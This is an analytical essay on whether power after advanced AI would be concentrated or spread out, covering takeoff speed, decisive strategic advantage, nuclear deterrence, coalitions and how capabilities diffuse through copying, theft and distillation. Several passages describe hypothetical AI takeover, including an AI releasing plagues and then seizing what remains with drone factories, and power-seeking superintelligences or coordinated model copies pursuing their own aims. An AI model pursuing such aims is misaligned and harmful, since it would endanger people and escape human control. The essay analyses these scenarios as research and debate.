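# Will power be concentrated or spread out after advanced AI? Copying, coordination costs and takeoff speed

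## What would it mean for power to be unipolar or multipolar after advanced AI?

Scholars of international politics often describe how power is distributed by counting poles, the actors strong enough that all the others have to take them into account. During the Cold War there were two, the United States and the Soviet Union. Writers on artificial intelligence apply the same idea to a future in which AI systems do most intellectual work as well as people can, and later much better. Such systems could run companies, design weapons, carry out research and build their own successors, so whoever controls the best of them might become far more powerful than everyone else. The question is whether power would then be unipolar, with one actor in charge, or multipolar, with several still strong enough to hold one another back.

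In a unipolar outcome, one actor has power that no other actor or coalition that could realistically form can check. In a multipolar outcome, two or more actors stay strong enough to check one another. They don't have to be equally strong. For example, a small state whose nuclear weapons would survive a first strike can check a much larger one.

A related term is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a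 singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. He gives no date, so his forecast is compatible with a long multipolar period after advanced AI arrives.

Neither outcome is clearly safer. Several independent powers can end up in arms races that all of them would rather avoid, and a singleton could prevent these. But Bostrom points out that if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole civilisation, because there is no healthier society to overtake it or take in its emigrants. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards the multipolar side because of a thought experiment. Suppose each new AI system has a one in ten chance of having values that suit humanity. If a single system dominates, humanity has a one in ten chance of a good outcome, whereas in a large population of systems, roughly a tenth would side with humanity. They concede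 that people might die as bystanders in wars between AI systems. The estimate for a large population is also reliable only if the systems' values are independent, and systems trained in similar ways would probably share many of the same faults.

### Why poles are hard to count

Suppose one company runs a million AI agents, some of them copies of one model and others built separately for separate jobs. The number of poles depends on what we count. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, and they have in mind systems that pursue power for themselves. On their usage, a world shaped by several such systems is multipolar, even if one company runs them all. If we instead count actors with the power to check others, the answer depends on whether the agents obey the company. If they do, the company and its agents are one pole. If the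 agents have their own aims and the means to defy the company, the company may no longer be a pole.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of a series of reading notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace (2014) observes that copies of a single AI might together outperform all of humanity without acting as one strategic unit, because different parties control different copies. A developer might sell versions of its system to many organisations, each of which adapts its version to its own goals. Grace adds that new technologies usually end up this way.

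A treaty complicates the distinction between unipolar and multipolar in a different way. Bostrom's concept of a singleton is broad enough to include an AI agreement signed by every state and backed by inspectors and real penalties, since a singleton can contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. He even allows that a self-enforcing moral code could be a singleton if it coordinated behaviour across world society. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry on the term sets a looser condition, that humanity behaves roughly like a coherent agent.

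Existing treaties fall short of that. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb three years later. A treaty that no state could leave or cheat on would pass, but whether the resulting world is also unipolar depends on who does the enforcing. If the treaty creates an agency with forces that no group of members could resist, that agency is the only pole. If the members police one another, each with its own strength, the world has one decision-making order and several poles, which makes it a singleton and a multipolar outcome at once. (The reverse is conceivable as well: a state with overwhelming power might decline to govern anyone else.)

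Whether power is unipolar or multipolar also depends on whether we are counting companies or states. Suppose three companies in one country have comparable AI systems and no other country has anything close. That world is multipolar among companies but may well be unipolar among states, because the country's government could take over all three. Bostrom expects governments that see a breakthrough coming to want to do this, and he distinguishes the people who build a system from the people who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators, and all of them worked under the US military, which was controlled by the US government.

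Power can also be assessed at the level of coalitions. Four states might each be too weak to restrain the strongest state but able to do it together. Whether power was multipolar would then depend on whether their coalition held under pressure. If every state ran copies of the same model, the world would be multipolar among states but would contain only one kind of AI. That would matter a great deal if the copies began to act together on aims of their own. The most relevant level for judging who holds power is the one at which somebody can give AI systems orders that nobody else can overrule.

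### Models, weights, compute and takeoff

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data instead of from rules that programmers wrote. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A frontier model performs at or near the best level reached so far. Developers often keep the weights of frontier models on their own servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and modify them, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies they have made.

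Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, needed to train and run a model. A thief can copy a model's weights like any large file, but stolen weights are of little use without a data centre, which the thief cannot copy.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Bostrom describes a point during takeoff, the crossover, after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, Grace's note on the relevant chapter, lists his three classes of takeoff by duration: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

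Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014) connects takeoff speed to polarity, using slightly looser boundaries (a fast takeoff can last weeks, and a slow one "many years or decades"). In a fast takeoff, the first project would almost certainly finish before a second had started, which favours a unipolar outcome. In a slow takeoff, several projects could be under way at once, with none ever far enough ahead to overwhelm the rest. A moderate takeoff could lead to either a unipolar or a multipolar outcome.

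This depends on how the length of the takeoff compares with the gap between rival projects. Grace reports that in the historical technology races Bostrom looked at, the gap ran from a few months to a few years. That is longer than a fast takeoff, shorter than a slow one, and about as long as a moderate one, so the outcome of a moderate takeoff is uncertain. Bostrom also warns that two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still end up very unequal if progress accelerates on the way.

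Bostrom's labels have not become standard. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, illustrates a slow takeoff with an economy that grows by 10 to 30% a year before it accelerates further. At 30%, output doubles in under three years, so a takeoff that CeSIA calls slow could fall into Bostrom's moderate class. Someone who argues that a "slow" takeoff will keep power spread out may therefore be arguing about the case that Bostrom left undecided.

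Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein go further with a simple model in which takeoff speed makes no difference. Two AI systems each need time *T* for takeoff, and the second starts *L* later than the first. After takeoff, the leader needs time *A* to prepare and carry out an attack, and the follower needs time *D* to put up a defence. The leader can strike at *T* + *A*, and the follower is safe from *L* + *T* + *D* onwards. The outcome is unipolar when *T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, which simplifies to *A* < *L* + *D* because *T* appears on both sides.

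The algebra is right, but the result depends on defining takeoff as the process that ends when a system first becomes able to attack or defend. Until then the follower is helpless, so if it lags by a month and an attack takes a week, the leader wins even after a twenty-year takeoff. Bostrom's expectation for slow takeoffs assumes instead that a follower one month behind after twenty years is almost as strong as the leader and has long been able to defend itself. Whether capability arrives gradually or at a threshold therefore matters at least as much as how long takeoff lasts.

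### Where the multipolar arguments came from

Much of this debate goes back to blog posts that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky exchanged in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published them as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He then asked why anyone who would not invest in UberTool should believe in an AI project of this kind.

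Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team showed the public a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He also listed factors that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest. He counted information leaks among those that narrow it, and thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than the earliest forms of life mainly because information leaked more easily.

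Yudkowsky accepted the factors on the list after Hanson reworded its framing, and added one he called recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the idea, and that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. The single example of Engelbart's team cannot settle that disagreement, because his tools never did the inventing themselves.

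The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for the multipolar side in a guest contribution to Grace's 2014 notes. New technologies normally diffuse, he wrote, and a small group with a technical edge will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the edge outweighs the difference in size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. His essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018) connected this to timing, claiming that in a slow takeoff other actors will already have AI nearly as good as the first developer's. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on a personal wiki, quotes this claim and offers a guess at the rest of the argument, which is that the runners-up can fight back fairly well and soon reach the leader's earlier level, though the leader has moved on by then.

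By the following year, the position was common enough that Kokotajlo, a critic of it, kept hearing it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he paraphrases supporters of the position as saying that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, that no project will out-invent the rest of the world combined, and that coalitions will form against whoever is in front. He adds that they often cited Christiano.

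### The three arguments, premise by premise

The first argument is about copying.

1. A leader's advantage consists mostly of things that others can copy, such as ideas, methods and model weights.
2. Rivals copy each advance before the leader can turn it into power that nobody can check.
3. Rivals have enough compute and skilled people to use what they copy.
4. Therefore no leader gets far enough ahead to dominate.

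Level matters here. Rapid copying among companies in one country would keep those companies in balance and do nothing for the balance between states.

Another argument concerns coordination costs, the time, effort and error that go into making many agents work as one.

1. To dominate, a project has to become more powerful than any coalition that the rest of the world could realistically form against it.
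2. Coordination costs rise as a project grows, until they eat up most of what further growth would bring.
3. They weigh more heavily on one giant project than on many rivals that trade and compete.
4. They persist when AI systems do most of the work.
5. Therefore no single project outgrows the rest of the world.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had already disputed the fourth premise. He agreed that bureaucracy and divided loyalties hold back large human organisations, but he thought the parts of an AI system need not have different preferences from the whole. Such a system would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire.

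The last argument is about timing.

1. Takeoff lasts long in comparison with the time by which the nearest rivals trail the leader.
2. Rivals that trail by a short time also stay close in capability throughout takeoff.
3. An actor close to the leader in capability can defend itself, alone or in a coalition.
4. Therefore several actors come through takeoff able to check one another.

This argument depends mostly on its second premise, which fails if progress accelerates steeply or if actors can defend themselves only after reaching a threshold. The first premise depends on the copying argument, because copying does much to keep rivals close behind the leader. A leader that prevented copying would therefore weaken two of the three arguments, and the case for a multipolar outcome would then depend mainly on coordination costs.

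## How large a lead would let one actor dominate the rest?

All three arguments conclude that no leader gets far enough ahead to dominate, so they depend largely on how big a lead domination requires. Bostrom calls a sufficient lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to make complete world domination possible. An actor with the ability to dominate may never use it. Kokotajlo thinks, for example, that people who had built an AI with the right values might use their lead to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects instead of taking over the world.

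Some definitions of a decisive strategic advantage are stricter than others. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the advantage relative to its time, since technology that was sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than destruction, because a dominant actor may also have to be safe from attack, now and later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how other governments might react to an American lead in AI, requires that the actor be able to get its way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. A state that could destroy every rival capital but would lose its own cities in reply meets neither definition.

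### The 10,000-fold sum

Christiano's 2014 estimate compares one project's budget with the world economy, which then produced a little under $80 trillion a year. If a team with a $1 billion budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would do $10 trillion worth of work at the old prices, about an eighth of the total. A commenter on Grace's notes objected that requiring a 10,000-fold gain was too strong. Christiano replied that the requirement was already lenient, because a gain of that size would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

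Budgets have grown enormously since then. The largest companies that build AI now each invest more than $100 billion a year, mostly in data centres. The table repeats the calculation with a round $100 billion, taking world output as about $115 trillion and world military spending as a little under $3 trillion.

| What the project has to match | Gain needed in 2014, on $1 billion | Gain needed now, on $100 billion |
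|---|---|---|
| World military spending | about 1,800 times | about 30 times |
| An eighth of world output | 10,000 times | about 140 times |
| All of world output | about 80,000 times | about 1,150 times |

The hurdle is roughly seventy times lower, but domination is not necessarily seventy times closer. The calculation assumes that AI multiplies what every dollar buys, but much of the money goes on chips and buildings that other firms make at their own pace. It also assumes that no one else becomes more productive. Suppose one company becomes 140 times as productive while three competitors of the same size become 100 times as productive. The leader then produces as much as 140 of the original companies, and its competitors together produce as much as 300. Domination depends on the gain over rivals, and several rivals now have budgets of this size, whereas the 2014 calculation was based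 on one small team.

Christiano saw one exception to this calculation. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, people would revalue what they owned, and a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% of them. He thought this unlikely, and it requires that almost nobody sees the change coming. That is harder to imagine now than in 2014, because investors are already bidding for AI companies in expectation of such a change.

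### Could a few decisive assets be enough?

The same commenter, diegocaleiro, thought world output was the wrong target, because a project that controlled the armies of the northern hemisphere would not need half the economy. He added that a project could also steal, and that it would eventually own most of the world's wealth if it took wealth faster than the world created it. Christiano answered that theft on this scale works only for someone better at it than everybody else, and that AI looked better suited to production than to war, which needs a lot of equipment and people. He expected governments to confiscate a dominant firm's assets before the firm could plunder theirs. He accepted that a sophisticated AI might do fairly well against a completely unprepared world, but doubted that the world would still be unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

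Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, makes the objection more specific by imagining an AI that is better at biological attack than humanity is at biological defence, and moderately good at logistics. It releases several plagues, then uses drone factories that it bought legally to take over what is left. A small edge in one field might be enough, because defenders have to stop every attack. But the AI also has to be able to rebuild afterwards. If it depends on power stations that people operate, killing those people would shut it down too.

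Sotala adds that how capable an attacker needs to be depends on its values. An AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi can use a plague, whereas one that wants living people to be happy needs subtler methods, which require more ability. The same reasoning applies to a government that wants to rule over a working economy. The attackers that care least about what survives therefore need the smallest lead.

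*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether any single asset would be decisive in contests between states. On one view it considers, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and better software doesn't produce them. It also argues that very advanced AI could give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival with today's AI, but not over one only slightly behind.

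### Does the required lead shrink as progress speeds up?

Kokotajlo measured the lead in years instead of productivity. He borrowed the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 91%. He conjectures that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of thirty years earlier. Most of his evidence concerns weapons. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks that fighter planes facing planes thirty years older would be limited only by how much ammunition they carried.

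Kokotajlo then applied Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Thirty years becomes 3 years at 10 times the speed and just under four months at 100 times. On that basis, he gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage even without a sudden jump, though he later corrected part of the argument.

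The division works only if everything that made thirty years decisive speeds up by the same factor. In thirty years a naval power designed better ships, built the yards, trained the crews and set up coaling stations. If AI made invention 100 times faster and construction only three times faster, a four-month lead would consist mostly of designs that had not yet been built. The political scientist James Fearon stresses this delay in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, a country still has to build factories and then reorganise its army to use the drones, and both involve thousands of decisions on which people disagree.

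Kokotajlo's own example has a similar weakness. He imagines all of Germany in 1939 transported to 1910, and guesses that it would rate 400 points above the rest of the world. But the real Germany depended on imports, many of them from the Soviet Union until 1941, and tsarist Russia could not have supplied the same goods. European industry in 1910 could not have produced enough fuel, or enough steel of the right quality, to keep a 1939 army moving. The tanks would win their first battles but might then run out of fuel. A defender of the example could answer that Germany would overrun western Europe before its stocks ran out and retool the factories there within a year or two. Nobody can settle this, but the objection applies quite well to AI, because a project three years ahead in software still buys its chips and electricity from the same economy as everyone else.

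Afghanistan in 2001 comes closer to a real test. Most of the Taliban's serious weapons dated from the Soviet war that ended in 1989, and the United States had the best-equipped army in the world. It drove the Taliban from power within months and lost to them twenty years later. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Luisa Rodriguez interviewed in November 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, uses this defeat and the one in Vietnam to argue that technological superiority doesn't translate straightforwardly into political control. (American aims were limited in both wars, so they say less about an attacker willing to do anything.)

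### Three historical cases

The Spanish conquests are the usual example of a small group defeating empires. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200. A commenter on Grace's notes argued that two such victories rule out luck. But smallpox reached the Aztec capital before it fell, the Inca empire had just been through a civil war, and Cortés was joined by tens of thousands of local allies and, in 1520, several hundred more Spaniards. Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI would have local allies too, and that it might take power by advising one side in a war between human factions.

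That reply seems right to me as far as it goes, because the conquests show that a modest force can bring down a state by exploiting its divisions. They don't show how much technology contributed. They also weren't quick everywhere, as an Inca successor state held out until 1572.

Industrial Britain had a longer lead over stronger opponents. It tried to keep that lead by banning the emigration of skilled workers until 1824 and the export of many machines until 1843, but failed. The lead still let it force China to open its ports in 1842. Yet Britain never dominated France or Russia, and by 1900 both Germany and the United States made more steel. Kokotajlo argues that the great powers kept one another in check, and that any of them could have taken most of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not been in the way. The British case therefore fits his conjecture without confirming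 it, since Britain gained an empire through a technological lead of decades over much of the world but could not command the peers over whom its lead was smaller.

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, people at the time seriously discussed using it to make the United States an unchallengeable world government, for instance by building up the arsenal and threatening to use it. It is unclear whether this would have worked. The arsenal was small, about 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948 by the government's later count, and the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. It might have responded to the destruction of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe.

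The American nuclear monopoly did not even prevent the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948. Winter-Levy attributes American restraint to politics: leaders thought the public would not tolerate a first strike, and they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor. The case is hard to interpret because the outcome would have looked much the same whether the United States lacked a decisive strategic advantage or had one and chose not to use it.

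### Nuclear retaliation

Any actor leading in AI faces rivals with nuclear weapons, an obstacle some writers think AI could quickly overcome. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who holds that after a rapid burst of AI progress, a lead of only months could be decisive, and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) says this would require an extremely rapid or discontinuous jump in military capability and some way to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

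Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. Fearon illustrates its effect with North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, a conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker side can hold out if it cares more about the outcome. If he is right, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

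Nikita Lalwani, interviewed with Winter-Levy, describes three ways to prevent a second strike: destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles. Submarines make the first especially hard, because the oceans are vast and almost opaque to radar, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, the probability of destroying all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If it must also destroy 100 mobile launchers at the same odds, the probability of destroying everything falls to about 33%. Real errors would probably not be independent, and one flaw in the tracking method could leave the whole fleet untouched.

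An attacker can't find out in advance whether its estimate of a 99% chance of success is right, because it can test a missile or a sensor but can't rehearse the whole strike against the real target. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success for thousands of uncertain steps that nobody has carried out together. Meanwhile, the defender can add decoys, move submarines into inland waters such as Lake Baikal, or hide weapons in the attacker's own country.

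A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why this uncertainty matters. Let *p* be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of making the attempt. The strike is worth making only if the prize exceeds

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

If we ignore *I*, a strike with even odds (*p* = 0.5) is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than *D*, the full damage of a nuclear reply. At *p* = 0.95, the prize needs to be worth only a nineteenth of *D*, though that is still enormous if the rival has a large arsenal. An attacker that cannot tell whether *p* is 0.5 or 0.95 therefore doesn't know how large the prize must be. The same paper exempts the AI race from this logic because it assumes that the first state to build human-level AI will absolutely dominate every other state and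 that no second strike will be possible. But a rival's submarines would still be at sea the day after the breakthrough, so the paper needs to explain how the leading state would stop them from retaliating.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes how a lead in AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Missile defence has favoured the attacker because an interceptor might cost $10 million and the missile it stops $1 million. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. If the leader's interceptors fell to $100,000 each while its rival still paid $1 million per missile, the advantage would shift to the defender. The leader could then afford radar satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

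The tenfold figure looks too high on Pimpale's own evidence. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, production costs make up 31 to 51% of spending, and research and administration make up the rest. If AI reduced research and administration costs to nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To reach ten, production costs would have to fall steeply as well. Pimpale argues that they would, because parts such as star trackers are expensive mainly because of the research and testing behind them. That is plausible for some parts, but a tenfold reduction would require cheap intellectual labour throughout the supply chain.

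Even then, the leader would have to finish before its rival responded. Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. Suppose the leader needs *B* years to build its counter to the rival's deterrent, and the rival notices after *H* years and then needs *R* years to restore the deterrent. The rival becomes temporarily vulnerable only if *B* < *H* + *R*.

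Thousands of new satellites are easy to see, which keeps *H* short. Better analysis of intelligence that a state already collects could stay hidden, so *H* could be long, and it needs little construction, so *B* would be short. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that *R* is generally very long for strategic systems, and that faster science might make it impossible to modify them in time. The most worrying breakthrough is therefore probably one in software that rivals don't notice. There is hardly any evidence for estimating these times. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that it is too early to assess the integration of AI into nuclear forces empirically.

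Deterrence is also limited to states with their own nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally, and it mainly protects what they would risk a nuclear war for. Fearon accepts that an early user of advanced AI might seize marginal territory. A nuclear arsenal does not prevent economic dominance or stop a faction from seizing the government that owns it.

### Coalitions against the leader

States without a deterrent have to rely on one another. Suppose the leader has 40% of the world's relevant power and four other states have 15% each. Together the four have 60%. If one stays neutral, the other three still outweigh the leader with 45%, but if two stay neutral, the remaining two have only 30% and the leader is stronger. The leader therefore doesn't need to outgrow the rest of the world if it can buy off or frighten two of the four. But coalitions sometimes hold. Kokotajlo puts the Axis powers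 of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, and most of the world ended up fighting them.

A coalition against an AI leader would probably have to pool its research. Kokotajlo expects this to be harder than running a trade embargo, because he thinks AI progress depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face. He also treats a successful coalition as another project, which could itself gain a decisive advantage. In that case, power would stay spread out only if the members each kept enough strength to restrain the others.

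Rivals may also act long before the leader is ready to dominate them. Pimpale notes that a state that sees its deterrent weakening could, among other options, sabotage training runs or disrupt supply chains, but that these work only if it uses them early. A state could attack because it believes a rival is close to being able to launch a disarming strike, even if Fearon is right that no such strike is feasible. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as the cause of an all-out race. An actor seeking dominance therefore needs a lead large enough to win at the end, and must also survive the years when its rivals can see the threat and are still able to stop it.

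## By what routes do AI capabilities pass from the leader to its rivals?

The copying argument assumes that rivals can get a leader's advances before the leader turns them into power that nobody can check. A rival might read the leader's papers, hire its staff, train models on its product's outputs, steal its files or work out the ideas independently. Several of these usually happen at once, so it is hard to tell afterwards which mattered.

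OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022), a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tried to separate the routes by which other developers came to have similar models. It followed nine such models and distinguished three mechanisms. In open publication, the follower downloads a model that somebody else has released. In replication, it tries to rebuild a particular model from what is known about it. In incremental research, it makes small changes to existing methods and ends up with something similar.

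The distinction changes the answer a good deal. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months, and it was also the first equally good model whose weights outsiders could get. Someone who looked only for deliberate copies would have concluded that GPT-3's abilities took almost two years to spread. (DeepMind also waited until December 2021 to describe Gopher, so outsiders could not have seen how close it was.)

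### Published methods and released weights

A published paper gives a rival the method, and sometimes the settings and code. The rival still needs data, engineers and a great deal of compute. According to Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, lack of compute held followers back more than anything else, and only well-funded companies and large collaborations built models like GPT-3.

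When a developer releases a model's weights, a rival with suitable hardware can have the finished model within hours, but it doesn't get the training data or the experience needed to build a successor. The rival also catches up only to the best model that someone has chosen to release.

Chinese companies have recently released many of the strongest open models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes openness as the way these fast followers won users abroad. On 16 October 2026, however, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 items to its list of controlled technology exports, many of them in AI, and told companies to register such exports in the meantime. It isn't clear what counts as exporting a model, which has no physical form.

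### Staff, proof that it works, and rediscovery

People who change employers take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from breaking down. Britain tried to stop this kind of knowledge from leaving the country by banning skilled workers from emigrating. But Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in an English cotton mill, left in 1789 and had spinning machinery working in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. In AI, several people who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in early 2021. By that December, Anthropic was publishing research on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, though its founders still had to raise the money for the computers.

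News that something works spreads faster than people can move, and it changes which projects are worth funding. Suppose an experiment costs $100 million and a laboratory gives it a 10% chance of success. The laboratory should go ahead only if success would be worth more than $1 billion. If a competitor then announces that it has succeeded, the laboratory might raise its estimate to 80%, and success would need to be worth only $125 million, though the laboratory would still have to find the method. Cottier thinks the publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up OpenAI's rivals, but OpenAI had also published a detailed paper, so we can't tell from his cases what publicity alone would have done.

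In independent rediscovery, a rival develops a capability without any help from the leader. For example, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a form of public-key encryption in 1973, and the agency kept it secret. Three researchers at MIT found essentially the same system in 1977 without knowing about his work. AI laboratories probably rediscover one another's methods faster than that, because they start from the same literature and use similar chips. But they also watch one another's announcements, so few of their discoveries are as independent as the one at MIT.

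### Theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of the model's abilities at once, though stolen weights have the same limits as released ones. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second office connection can transfer in a little over two hours. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly online within about a week.

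Stolen code and designs help with the next model but take much longer to use. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union a description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet test, in August 1949, used a close copy. The Soviets spent much of the time in between finding uranium and building a reactor to make plutonium. A laboratory with stolen training code and too few chips would face a similar delay.

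### Distillation

Distillation needs only access to a model's answers. Developers often use it on their own models to make small versions that are cheaper to run. A rival could use it on somebody else's model roughly as follows.

1. It starts with a "student" model that already reads and writes well, either its own or an open-weight one.
2. It writes many questions about the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty code.
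3. It sends them to the "teacher", the stronger model, and stores the answers, with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
4. It discards bad answers, for instance by running the code.
5. It trains the student to reproduce the rest.

The last step works on tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce one at a time. If the teacher answered question *x* with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

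loss = −Σ log *q*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁),

where *q* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The loss would be zero if the student were certain to write the same answer. A developer distilling its own model can go further and show the student the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token. A customer normally sees only the token that the teacher chose, and so learns less from each answer.

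The teacher model can also grade the student model's work. The grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high grades.

Distillation tends to pass on less than the teacher model's full ability, for several reasons. The student model learns about what its training questions cover, and no set of questions covers everything. Companies often hide the teacher's reasoning, so the student trains on conclusions without the steps that led to them. The student also trains on the teacher's mostly correct answers, so it gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Finally, a small student can't store as much as a large teacher.

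DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models using about 800,000 examples and measured how much performance was lost. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, one with 7 billion solved 55.5% and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. The 32-billion-parameter model fell further behind on graduate-level science questions, scoring 62.1% against R1's 71.5%, perhaps because these questions require more stored knowledge. DeepSeek had unlimited access to R1, so an outsider would probably have done worse.

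A student model can exceed these limits by learning from several teachers and then improving through its own reinforcement learning, if its developer has the compute.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a quick route. Within about two months of the release of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had selected some 5,000 of its answers and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's model Qwen. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes the project and reports the researchers' warning that too much distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

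### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models in breach of its terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

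Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had sent a memo to the US House select committee on China. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and of using new methods to hide what it was doing, Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that disguised where the requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters, according to The News.

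The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer gained. Anthropic's count for DeepSeek is less than 1% of the total, and less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek had used to distil R1. MiniMax's count of 13 million is about 16 times the size of that set.

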